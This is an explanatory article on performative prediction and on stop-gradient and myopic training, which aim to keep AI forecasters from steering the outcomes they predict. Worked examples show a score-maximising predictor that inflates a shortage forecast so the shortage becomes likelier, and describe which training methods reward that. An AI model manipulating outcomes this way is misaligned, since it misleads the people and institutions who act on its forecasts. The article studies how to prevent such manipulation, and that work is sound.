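# Stop-gradient and myopic training of predictors whose predictions affect outcomes

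## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A predictor is a system, usually a neural network, that gives probabilities for outcomes. When its predictions can affect what happens, it can score well either by working out what will happen or by issuing predictions that make the world easier to predict. Stop-gradient training and myopic training both try to train only the first of these. Stop-gradient training treats the outcome as a constant when calculating how to adjust the network, so no adjustment is rewarded for changing the outcome. Myopic training judges each prediction only on its own score and ignores its effect on later predictions.

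Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that invalidated the forecast. In AI safety, the concern centers on "oracles", highly capable AIs that make forecasts and do not autonomously pursue goals. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that an oracle could be safer than an AI that acts, while still being useful. Oracles are much less appealing if their predictions affect the world and their training rewards them for steering it toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

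### Forecasts that moved what they forecast

Suppose a government office publishes a weekly forecast of the probability that shops will run out of toilet paper. If the forecast is 2%, nobody reacts. If it is 60%, many people buy a few extra packs, the shelves empty, and the country has a shortage that would not have happened without the forecast.

Something close to this happened in December 1973, when Harold Froehlich, a congressman from Wisconsin, warned of a potential toilet paper shortage. Johnny Carson's television writers used the line without the word "potential", and Carson told an audience of almost 20 million that the shortage was acute. According to CBS News' *Remembering the great toilet paper shortage of 1973*, shoppers then rushed to the supermarkets, and a month later the Scott Paper Company was rationing its deliveries and blaming unfounded rumours.

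There are better figures for Britain's petrol rush of September 2021. *Petrol crisis*, in The Week, describes how reports of shortages set off the panic while ministers insisted there was plenty of petrol. According to government figures in the trade magazine Forecourt Trader, average sales per filling station rose from 20,131 litres on the Thursday to 35,937 on the Friday. Deliveries barely changed, from 17,560 litres to 17,740, so the jump in demand drained the tanks.

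Such stories can exaggerate how much a prediction changes behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *News about shortages only triggers stockpiling when shoppers start searching online*, reports a study by Loreta Axhami and colleagues on whether shortage news makes people buy more. In an online experiment with 183 people in Italy, those who read a made-up article about an egg shortage planned to buy 11.6 eggs on average, compared with 9.2 among those who read that eggs were plentiful. In five years of loyalty-card records for 500 shoppers in Albania, news coverage of shortages was associated with bigger baskets only when people were also searching online for information about shortages. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, similarly interprets earlier research on public forecasts as showing that their effects on behaviour are mixed and depend on context, and that commentators often overstate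 them.

A forecast's influence is clearest when someone who reads it controls the outcome. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. DL News reports that Armstrong told listeners he had been tracking the market.

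### Scores, responses and fixed points

A scoring rule turns a predicted probability and an outcome into a score, which can be used to train or pay a forecaster. Under a *proper scoring rule*, honest predictions get the best expected score, provided the prediction cannot affect the outcome. Formally, S(p, q) denotes the expected score of prediction p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever p ≠ q.

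Two strictly proper rules are very common. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its negative is the loss that developers use to pretrain large language models. The quadratic score equals twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Suppose the true chance of a shortage is 30%. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who announces 30% has an expected score of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for announcing 50% and 0.40 for announcing 0%.

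That calculation assumed that the true probability stayed at 30% whatever the forecaster announced. When shoppers hear the announcement, it changes that probability. The *response function* f gives the true probability of the outcome, f(p), after the forecaster has made prediction p. A *fixed point* is a prediction that is accurate after it has been made, so that f(p) = p.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can influence its outcome and still be accurate. Morgenstern had thought this impossible for economic forecasts. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, where the outcome equals the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument with a square whose diagonal contains all the points where outcome equals prediction. Any continuous curve across the square from f(0) on the left edge to f(1) on the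 right edge must touch that diagonal.

There may be several fixed points, though, and then accuracy alone does not settle what to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding from the prediction whether to withdraw their money. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

where p is the predicted probability of a run. It has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 30%, the real chance comes out near 25%; if it announces 75%, the real chance comes out near 77%.

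All three fixed points are perfectly accurate, yet they don't pay the same. Under the quadratic rule the expected score is 0.82 at 10%, 0.52 at 60% and 0.82 again at 90%. The 60% prediction does badly because the event it leaves behind is close to a coin toss, and nobody can score well on a coin toss. Meanwhile the rule pays exactly as much for a probable bank run as for a probable quiet week, which is not how the depositors would see it. (Fixed points are not even the best a score-maximiser can do: Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the prediction with the highest expected score is almost never one of them.)

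*Manipulation* means choosing a prediction partly because of what it will bring about. A predictor that announces a 90% chance of a bank run because a near-certain run is easier to score well on is manipulating, even though the 90% is exactly right. Manipulation in this sense requires neither malice nor self-awareness.

### How a network learns to predict

A neural network computes its prediction from an input and many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that is lower for better predictions, such as the negative of a proper score. For each weight, the training software computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if raising a weight by 0.001 would lower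 the loss by 0.002, the slope is −2, so gradient descent raises that weight a little. The process then repeats with new examples, often millions of times.

When a prediction is performative, changing the model's weights can affect the loss in two ways. It changes the prediction, which then fits a given outcome better or worse. The new prediction also changes what the shoppers do, and so changes the outcome. Ordinary training on recorded data ignores this second effect because it treats the outcome as a fixed number. Other set-ups can include it, for instance when the software has a differentiable model of how people respond, or when it learns by trial and error from scores that arrive later. A *stop-gradient* passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when the software computes gradients. Developers can apply it to the outcome to exclude the shoppers' response from the gradient.

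### Three complaints that need separating

People may object to a performative prediction because it was inaccurate, because the predictor chose it for its effects, or because it had effects nobody chose. Each problem can occur without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest.

A prediction can make itself inaccurate without any manipulation. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a service that predicts the fastest route to a destination, after which so many drivers take the route that it clogs up. This kind of inaccuracy isn't always bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. A high-risk prediction can trigger extra care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction wrong but is the outcome the hospital wanted.

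A predictor can manipulate outcomes and still be perfectly accurate, as the bank example shows. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can lower its loss: *learning*, which is fitting the data as they currently are, and *steering*, which is pushing the population towards data on which the loss is lower. Oesterheld and colleagues treat honest fixed points as a useful standard but concede that one might care about more than accuracy. For a superhuman oracle, they would ideally want a system that does not think about how to influence the world at all or, failing that, one that picks good fixed points over bad ones.

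A prediction can also change its outcome without anyone intending it to. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. Researchers train a model on old records to predict six-month survival, and the centre then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model still separates likely survivors from the rest at least as well as before. A hospital that monitored only this ability to rank patients would see no problem. This harm arises even though the model was trained on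 records from before it was used, so its training could not have favoured predictions for their effects.

Stop-gradient and myopic training are meant to remove a predictor's incentive to manipulate outcomes. A predictor without that incentive still influences outcomes, and in the bank example it still has to publish some number. So a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy would not prove that the training had failed to remove the incentive, nor would a string of accurate predictions prove that it had succeeded.

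### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed or pursued

Saying what would count as success takes a finer vocabulary than "has an incentive" and "has none". Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, supply one. Their running example is a system that recommends news articles and whose performance measure is how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better, or by changing who reads the site so that the remaining readers are easier to predict. They use four terms for an incentive such as the one to drive awkward readers away:

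- *Present*: the behaviour would improve performance. If some types of reader are easier to predict than others, this incentive is present whether or not any algorithm ever finds it.
- *Hidden*: the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. A myopic recommender whose updates take no account of who comes back tomorrow is the standard case.
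- *Revealed*: the learner would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. An outer loop, meaning a process that compares whole training runs or models by their results, can reveal the incentive, because versions of the recommender that happened to shed awkward readers show better results and the loop keeps them.
- *Pursued*: the learner actually does it. The recommender puts inflammatory articles at the top, moderate readers leave, and accuracy goes up.

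A system may not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is still too hard for it, or because another way of improving works better. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't show whether an incentive is hidden or the system isn't yet capable enough to exploit a revealed one. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues built tiny test environments, simple enough that a learner would be sure to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

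Hiding incentives is routine in machine learning. Krueger and colleagues point out that a model would always score better by fitting itself to the test questions, so developers keep those questions away from it. Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, and a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' tastes will still change some of them incidentally. They think hiding the incentive is often better than giving the recommender an incentive to keep tastes fixed, since people should be free to change their minds after a good argument.

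Stop-gradient training may remove the incentive to influence outcomes or only hide it, depending on what counts as performance. Read literally, the definition of "present" doesn't mention gradients. If shoppers still react to the forecast, and someone still scores it against what happened, then a forecast that influences shoppers in a way that makes it more accurate still scores better, however the gradients were computed. On that reading, a stop-gradient can only hide the incentive, and Krueger and colleagues warn that seemingly innocuous changes to a learning algorithm can reveal hidden incentives. One could instead argue that the incentive is absent if the only score that ever matters, in training and in every later choice between models, gives no credit for moving the outcome. That condition is much stronger than blocking one gradient, because it applies to every person or process that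 ever selects a model by its results.

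## Splitting the gradient into an accuracy part and an influence part

A few lines of calculus show exactly what a stop-gradient removes. Take the weekly shortage forecast again. The office announces a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if the shops run out and 0 if they don't. The forecaster's score is −(p − y)², which is the squared error with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Forecasters know the squared error as the Brier score. (For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score used earlier equals 1 − 2(p − y)², so the two scores always rank forecasts in the same order.)

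If the true probability of a shortage is q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −p² + 2pq − q.

Raising p slightly while q stays fixed changes this at the rate 2(q − p). Raising q slightly while p stays fixed changes it at the rate 2p − 1. But shoppers hear the announcement, so q is really f(p), and it moves with p at a rate equal to the slope f′(p). Adding up both effects gives the total derivative:

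d/dp S(p, f(p)) = 2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) f′(p).

The *fit term*, 2(f(p) − p), is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so following it makes the forecast more accurate. The *influence term*, (2p − 1) f′(p), measures how much the score changes because the forecast changes the chance of a shortage. A more likely shortage improves the score when p is above 50% and lowers it when p is below 50%. A network's weights affect the score only through p, so the gradient for each weight is the sum of these two terms times the derivative of p with respect to that weight.

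With a stop-gradient on f, written ⊥, the objective becomes S(p, ⊥f(p)). This treats the slope of f as zero, which removes the influence term and leaves the fit term unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no mathematical function behaves like ⊥, because ⊥ returns its input unchanged, and any function that does so has slope 1, not 0. ⊥ is an instruction to the software, which the machine learning library TensorFlow provides as stop_gradient and PyTorch as detach.

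Researchers on performative prediction make the same split for all kinds of models. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the loss with two copies of the model's parameters, one that makes the predictions and one that people react to. The gradient with respect to the first copy is the fit term, which they write ∇1, and the gradient with respect to the second is the influence term, ∇2. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, call ∇1 the easy part and ∇2 the hard part, because computing ∇2 requires knowing how people adapt.

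### The shortage forecast, worked through

Suppose f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The chance of a shortage is 36% if the office announces 0%, and it rises by four percentage points for every ten added to the announcement. The table gives both terms at several announcements.

| Announced p | True probability f(p) | Fit term | Influence term | Total | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.250 |
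| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.04 | −0.234 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.232 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.36 | +0.32 | −0.04 | −0.234 |

A learner with a stop-gradient follows the fit column. In this example, its prediction rises from 0.50 or falls from 0.90 and stops at 0.60, which matches the true probability there. A learner without the stop-gradient follows the total, which is still positive at 0.60, so its prediction keeps rising to 0.80, where the true probability is 0.68.

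The forecast that is wrong by 12 points scores better than the accurate one because it makes the outcome more predictable. The expected score can also be written as −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), where (p − q)² is the penalty for inaccuracy and q(1 − q) is the penalty for the event being uncertain. At 0.60 the forecast is accurate, so the only penalty is 0.240 for uncertainty. At 0.80 the inaccuracy penalty is 0.0144, but the probability of a shortage rises to 68%, which lowers the uncertainty penalty to 0.2176. The total penalty is 0.008 lower, an improvement of about 3%. The office gets this improvement by overstating the danger and making a shortage eight points more likely.

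### How far a score-maximiser misreports

Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how general this is. They consider an expert, human or AI, who knows the response function f and reports the prediction p that maximises S(p, f(p)).

Their finding that the best report is almost never a fixed point follows from the two terms. At a fixed point the fit term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the influence term is zero there too. Under the squared-error score, this happens only if the fixed point is exactly 50% or the response function is flat there. The theorem covers any twice-differentiable strictly proper score. It assumes a smooth response function drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any particular combination of value and slope. Under those conditions, the influence term has probability zero of vanishing at a fixed point between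 0 and 1.

The problem can occur even when the response to the forecast is mild. For any strictly proper score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function that dampens every change in the forecast and has that probability as its only fixed point, yet some other report scores better than the fixed point. The shortage example is of this kind, since a ten-point change in the announcement moves the real chance by only four points.

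They also prove limits on the size of the error. Write G(p) for the expected score of an accurate forecast of p, and g(p) for the slope of G. Every smooth proper score then has the total derivative g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p) f′(p). At the best report this is zero (unless the best report is 0 or 1), so

p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p) / g′(p).

For the squared-error score, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½), which at 0.80 gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, as in the table. It is at most half the steepest slope of the response function, so if that slope is 0.4, the error can be up to 20 points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope, or roughly 9 points here.

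Simulations with linear response functions reached these limits for every slope up to 0.5. If the example is changed to f(p) = 0.40 + 0.4p, the best report is that a shortage is certain, even though its real probability is then 80%. That report would never be best under the logarithmic score, because the penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite.

For yes-or-no events, a better choice of proper score can solve the problem in theory. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the slope of the response function has a known bound, some proper score keeps the error as small as one likes. However, every score that does this has very uneven stakes. In their example, a human forecaster could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. An AI trained on such a score might predict well in one range and badly in another. With three or more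 outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an error below a certain level, which is roughly proportional to the forecast's influence.

To test more outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions over five outcomes and computed the best report for each, dropping 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Across their simulations, they describe errors of more than 5–10% as common. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome (0.31). Because the response functions were made up, these figures indicate how badly a score-maximiser would misreport if it had a certain amount of influence, but not how much influence real forecasts have.

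All of these results apply to a predictor that maximises S(p, f(p)), and training a network on a proper score doesn't guarantee that it will do so. Both learners in the table were trained with the same scoring rule and faced the same shoppers, but they ended up 20 points apart because they followed different updates. Predicting where a real system will end up therefore requires knowing how its training estimates the gradient.

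### Which training methods leave the influence term out

In the simplest live set-up, the network announces p, and the developers record at the end of the week whether there was a shortage. The software cannot differentiate through what happens in the supermarket, so it treats the outcome y as a constant when it differentiates the score −(p − y)², which gives 2(y − p). Suppose the network announces 0.80, and a shortage then occurs 68% of the time. The gradient is +0.4 when there is a shortage and −1.6 when there isn't. The average is −0.24, which equals the fit term in the table and pushes the forecast down towards 0.60.

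So this kind of training has the effect of a stop-gradient even if no one adds one. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson trace this to the order of two operations. Differentiating each outcome's score and then averaging over outcomes gives only the fit term, while averaging first and then differentiating gives both terms, because the probabilities in the average depend on p.

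Developers need an explicit stop-gradient when the software contains a differentiable model of the audience. Góis and colleagues built such a model for a simulated group game, in which a network predicts who will cooperate and the players trust its predictions according to its past accuracy. When they trained the network to increase cooperation, the gradient ran back through the players' decision rule. They split this gradient into an "accuracy" part, which keeps the players' trust, and a "steering" part, which uses that trust to change what the players do. A stop-gradient on the players' behaviour would remove both parts and leave no gradient for training, because the predictions affect cooperation only through what the players do.

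Other training methods bring the influence term back without differentiating through anything in the world. Policy gradients, a family of methods from reinforcement learning, are the most important. Here the network doesn't commit to a single number. It samples a forecast from a probability distribution π, receives a score R, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring forecasts become more likely. The update is an average of

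R × ∇ log π(p),

where ∇ log π(p) is the direction that makes forecast p more likely. The response function appears nowhere in this formula. It still affects R, however, because the outcome that determines the score came about after shoppers heard p. On average R equals S(p, f(p)), so the method climbs the full objective.

If the network announces 0.60 in some weeks and 0.80 in others, its average scores are −0.240 and −0.232 respectively, and training gradually shifts it towards 0.80. This can happen even if the network doesn't represent shoppers at all.

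It would be slow, though, because individual scores vary by far more than 0.008 from week to week. The office would need about 5,500 announcements of each forecast before the gap reached two standard errors. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, policy gradients reveal the incentive, but a system with little experience or little influence may not learn to pursue it.

Learning a value function gives the same result. The system tries forecasts at random and learns to estimate the score each one tends to receive, then announces the forecast with the highest estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues and Treutlein and Hudson both note that the estimates converge to S(p, f(p)), which peaks at 0.80 in the example.

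Performative gradient descent, a method from Izzo and colleagues, restores the influence term. It starts with a few ordinary blocked updates and records how the data changed after each. From those changes it estimates the slope of the response, computes ∇2 and adds it to ∇1. In the shortage example, the office might announce 60% and then 70%, for several weeks each, see shortages in 60% and 64% of weeks, and estimate a slope of 0.4. Izzo and colleagues give a simple case in which the blocked learner, if it settles, does so at twice the optimal parameter value.

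Later papers refine the estimate. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) treats each data point as a fixed random draw plus a shift caused by the model, so that software can differentiate the shift directly. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates how the data would change if the model's parameters were slightly higher or lower. All three papers aim for the lowest loss after people have reacted, and a blocked gradient is a defect by that standard. A developer who wants an oracle that doesn't steer has the opposite aim, so for that developer these papers describe what to avoid.

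### Language models trained to forecast

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning, mostly with policy gradients, to train language models as forecasters. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative squared error, −(p − y)², as the reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and in a second experiment added 100,000 machine-generated questions. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecast from seven runs had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

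The training questions had all been settled before the model saw them, although it saw them in date order and only once each, as if events were unfolding live. One Polymarket question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event that day. A speaker who sees a forecast on such a question before the event can settle it himself, as Brian Armstrong did on the Coinbase call. But the model made its forecasts after the events, so no speaker could react to them and the response function was flat. With f′(p) = 0, the influence term is zero under every training method, including policy gradients.

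The same holds for most of the later work:

- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the logarithmic score on 5,120 past events. They describe the outcomes as independent of the model, which is correct for events that are already over.
- *Do Your Own Research* (2026) let a model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, and filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. The model finished very slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with an average squared error of 0.254 against 0.256.
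- *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents that research an event and forecast it on several dates, using the event's eventual outcome as the reward.
- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) and its conference version, *Curating the Future*, turn daily news stories into forecasting questions, with a stored news archive to keep later information out.

The project's blog post, *OpenForecaster*, explains that the developers use past events because they would have to wait weeks for any feedback on real future events. Safety is not a reason for this choice, and a developer with enough patience or enough short-term questions could train on live events.

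*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) did use open questions, the 512 with the most trading on Polymarket. However, the reward was based on how close the model's forecast came to the current market price, rather than on the eventual outcome, on the theory that a price is a less noisy target than a single yes or no. Levy collected the prices as fixed numbers, so the model couldn't influence them. If traders could see the forecasts and the target were tomorrow's price, the response function might be steep, since a forecast can move a price much more easily than it can move an election.

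### Forecasts that share an outcome

If someone does train a forecaster on open questions and publishes its forecasts, whether the influence term returns depends on a detail of the algorithm. Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model writes several forecasts for the same question, and training reinforces those that scored better than the group's average. When the question is about the real world, all the forecasts in the group are scored against the same outcome.

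Suppose the group contains the forecasts 0.60 and 0.80. If the office publishes 0.80, the chance of a shortage is 68%, and the expected scores are −0.232 for 0.80 and −0.224 for 0.60. If the office publishes 0.60 instead, they are −0.280 for 0.80 and −0.240 for 0.60. The 0.60 forecast scores higher either way. Publishing 0.80 makes the week more predictable, which raises both scores, but subtracting the group's average removes this shared gain. When the response function is linear and the model's forecasts scatter symmetrically around their mean, the influence term cancels exactly, leaving only the fit term.

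Preference training has a similar structure. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) has a model generate pairs of forecasts for a resolved question, then trains it to prefer whichever forecast was closer to what happened. If the event didn't occur, a forecast of 5% is preferred to one of 10%. Both forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so changing that outcome can't give either one an advantage over the other.

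The method provides this protection only by accident, and small changes remove it. Turtel and colleagues got their most accurate forecasts by combining seven runs of an algorithm called ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected score instead of the group's average. An estimate made before the outcome is known can't cancel a gain that came from changing the outcome. The full influence term therefore returns if the model makes one forecast per question, the office publishes it, and training compares the forecast's score with such an estimate.

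Developers who want to be sure of the block can build it into training. Oesterheld and colleagues mention decoupled approval, a reinforcement learning technique that samples the action a system takes separately from the action that receives feedback. For a forecaster, that would mean publishing one sampled forecast and training on another, so that the scored forecast has no effect on the outcome.

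If the influence term returned, it would be hard to detect from the forecasts alone. In the shortage example it pushes the forecast towards certainty, but so do ordinary training faults. Turtel and colleagues found that standard GRPO, without extra safeguards, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The cause was a step that divides each group's scores by their spread.

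To see why, suppose the true probability is 70% and the model compares forecasts of 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't, so its average score is worse. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes a big loss count no more than a small win, so the 90% forecast comes out ahead because it wins more often. Without that step, only 7.9% of forecasts were so extreme. The model trained only on settled questions, so none of this overconfidence came from an incentive to influence outcomes.

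AI forecasters may soon be used on open questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the best AI systems are approaching the accuracy of top human forecasters on geopolitics and current affairs. Mantic hopes that such forecasts will improve decisions across the economy and in government. A forecast that informs a government's decision could change the outcome it predicts.

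A model trained only on settled questions will have had no reward for steering by the time it can influence outcomes. This doesn't guarantee how it will behave, since Treutlein and Hudson caution that a trained model may pursue a different objective in situations its training didn't cover. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes a similar point about models that learn from historical data and are then deployed where they know they can affect the outcome. Further training after deployment would also reward steering through the score. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, describes feedback loops during deployment as "under active exploration" but doesn't test any. Its algorithm samples four forecasts per event and subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score. Even if the forecasts were published, this would cancel most of the influence term as long as all four shared one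 outcome.

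## Where training with a stop-gradient settles

When training leaves out the influence term, a forecast stops moving only where the fit term is zero, which is at 60% in the shortage example. Other response functions have several such points, and training may never reach some of them. The final forecast depends on how people respond, the size of the training steps and the starting forecast.

### Performative stability

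The name for such a resting point comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Performative Prediction* set up the mathematical framework that later work uses. They call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model's own deployment produced. Retraining a stable model on the data it caused gives the same model back. For a single forecast p*, the condition is

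p* = argmax over p of S(p, f(p*)).

A performatively stable forecast p* maximises S(p, f(p*)), where the true probability stays at f(p*) as p varies. A performatively optimal forecast instead maximises S(p, f(p)), where the probability changes with the forecast. In the shortage example, 60% is stable and 80% is optimal.

Under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson give a short proof. Suppose p* is a fixed point, so the true probability after announcing p*, f(p*), is p* itself. Under a proper score, no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probability, so p* is stable. Conversely, suppose p* is stable. Then p* is a best forecast when the true probability is f(p*). Under a strictly proper score, the only best forecast is f(p*) itself, so p* = f(p*).

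The proof assumes that the forecaster can output any probability. A network that answers thousands of questions with the same weights may not be able to. Its weights can be stable while individual answers remain inaccurate, because every change that improves one answer makes another worse.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, the chance of heads might be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster trained on tosses made while the published forecast was always 50% would announce 70%, which would raise the real chance to 74%. The stable forecast is 75%, which equals the real chance when that forecast is published. The optimal forecast under squared error is about 83%, although the real chance is then only about 77%.

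For the quadratic score and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the slope of the response function never exceeds some L below 1, the distance between the optimal forecast and the fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times the optimal forecast's distance from 50%. For the shortage forecast, this bound is (0.4/0.6) × 30 = 20 points, which is exactly the gap between the fixed point at 60% and the optimal forecast at 80%. In their simulations with five outcomes, the distance averaged 0.15 and exceeded 0.21 in a quarter of cases.

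### A report and a world model

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the fixed points as the equilibria of a two-player game. One player picks the report p and receives S(p, q), so its best reply is p = q. The other picks q, an estimate of the event's probability, and receives −½(f(p) − q)², so its best reply is q = f(p), the event's probability after the report. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own number, so both equations hold and p = f(p).

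This requires the players to choose at the same time. If the report comes first and the estimate adjusts to it, the first player can rely on q = f(p), so it maximises S(p, f(p)). In the shortage example, it picks 80%.

The two players could be parts of one predictor. Treutlein and Hudson imagine an AI that learned from historical data to model the world and to match its reports to that model, without being rewarded for steering outcomes. When this AI forecasts something that people will react to, its world model adjusts to the forecast, the forecast adjusts to the model, and so on until the two agree. An agent that uses causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes, would be in the same position if it regarded its report as correlated with the event but not a cause of it.

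An equilibrium is only a place where this adjustment could stop, and getting there depends on how the adjustment works.

### Full retraining and small steps

The simplest procedure is full retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization. The developers publish a forecast, collect the outcomes, fit the best forecast to them, publish that and repeat. When the published forecast is p, the outcome has probability f(p), so the best fit is f(p) and each round replaces p with f(p). Starting from 90%, the shortage office would announce 72%, then 64.8%, then 61.9%, approaching a limit of 60%.

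Near a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope f′, so retraining converges locally if the slope is between −1 and 1.

With the squared-error score and a learning rate α, each gradient step moves the forecast p only part of the way to f(p). The step adds 2α(f(p) − p) to the forecast, which multiplies the error by 1 − 2α(1 − f′). If f′ is below 1, however negative, a small enough α puts this factor between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks.

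Negative slopes are common in traffic, where drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam. Suppose the chance that a tunnel jams is f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. The fixed point is 50%, and the slope there is −1.5. Both learners below start at 52%, and the second uses α = 0.1.

| Round | Full retraining | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 47.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 50.5% |
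| 3 | 43.3% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 50.1% |

Retraining overshoots by more each round until, from the eighth round on, it alternates between announcing that a jam is certain, which empties the tunnel, and announcing that there will be no jam, which fills it. The small steps halve the error each round. They would converge here for any α below 0.4. At α = 0.5, a step goes all the way to f(p), which is the same as retraining.

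Treutlein and Hudson prove the general version for yes-or-no events. If the score is smooth and its fit term doesn't vanish around a fixed point, small enough steps from nearby starting points converge to that point when f′ is below 1 there. In their published paper, Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence for any number of outcomes, but only under a stricter condition, which would exclude the tunnel. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so small steps may well converge more often than the theorem guarantees.

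If the slope is above 1, neither method converges. When the forecast is slightly too high, the true probability is higher still, so fitting the forecast to the outcomes raises it further.

A developer who knows that the response is linear can skip most of the rounds. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds of retraining reveal the strength of the response. The shortage office's forecast fell by 18 points in the first round and by 7.2 in the second. The ratio of the two is the slope, 0.4, and from this the office can calculate that the fixed point is 60% and announce it the next week. (The same slope is all it would need to calculate the optimal report of 80%, so knowing how people respond helps an honest forecaster and a manipulative one alike.)

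### When training doesn't settle

For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. For one probability and squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the response function is never steeper than 1. They also show that every assumption of the theorem is necessary, by constructing for each one a case in which dropping it makes retraining fail.

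A stable forecast may also not exist. In another of their examples, the event is certain if the forecast is below 50% and impossible otherwise. No forecast is accurate, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

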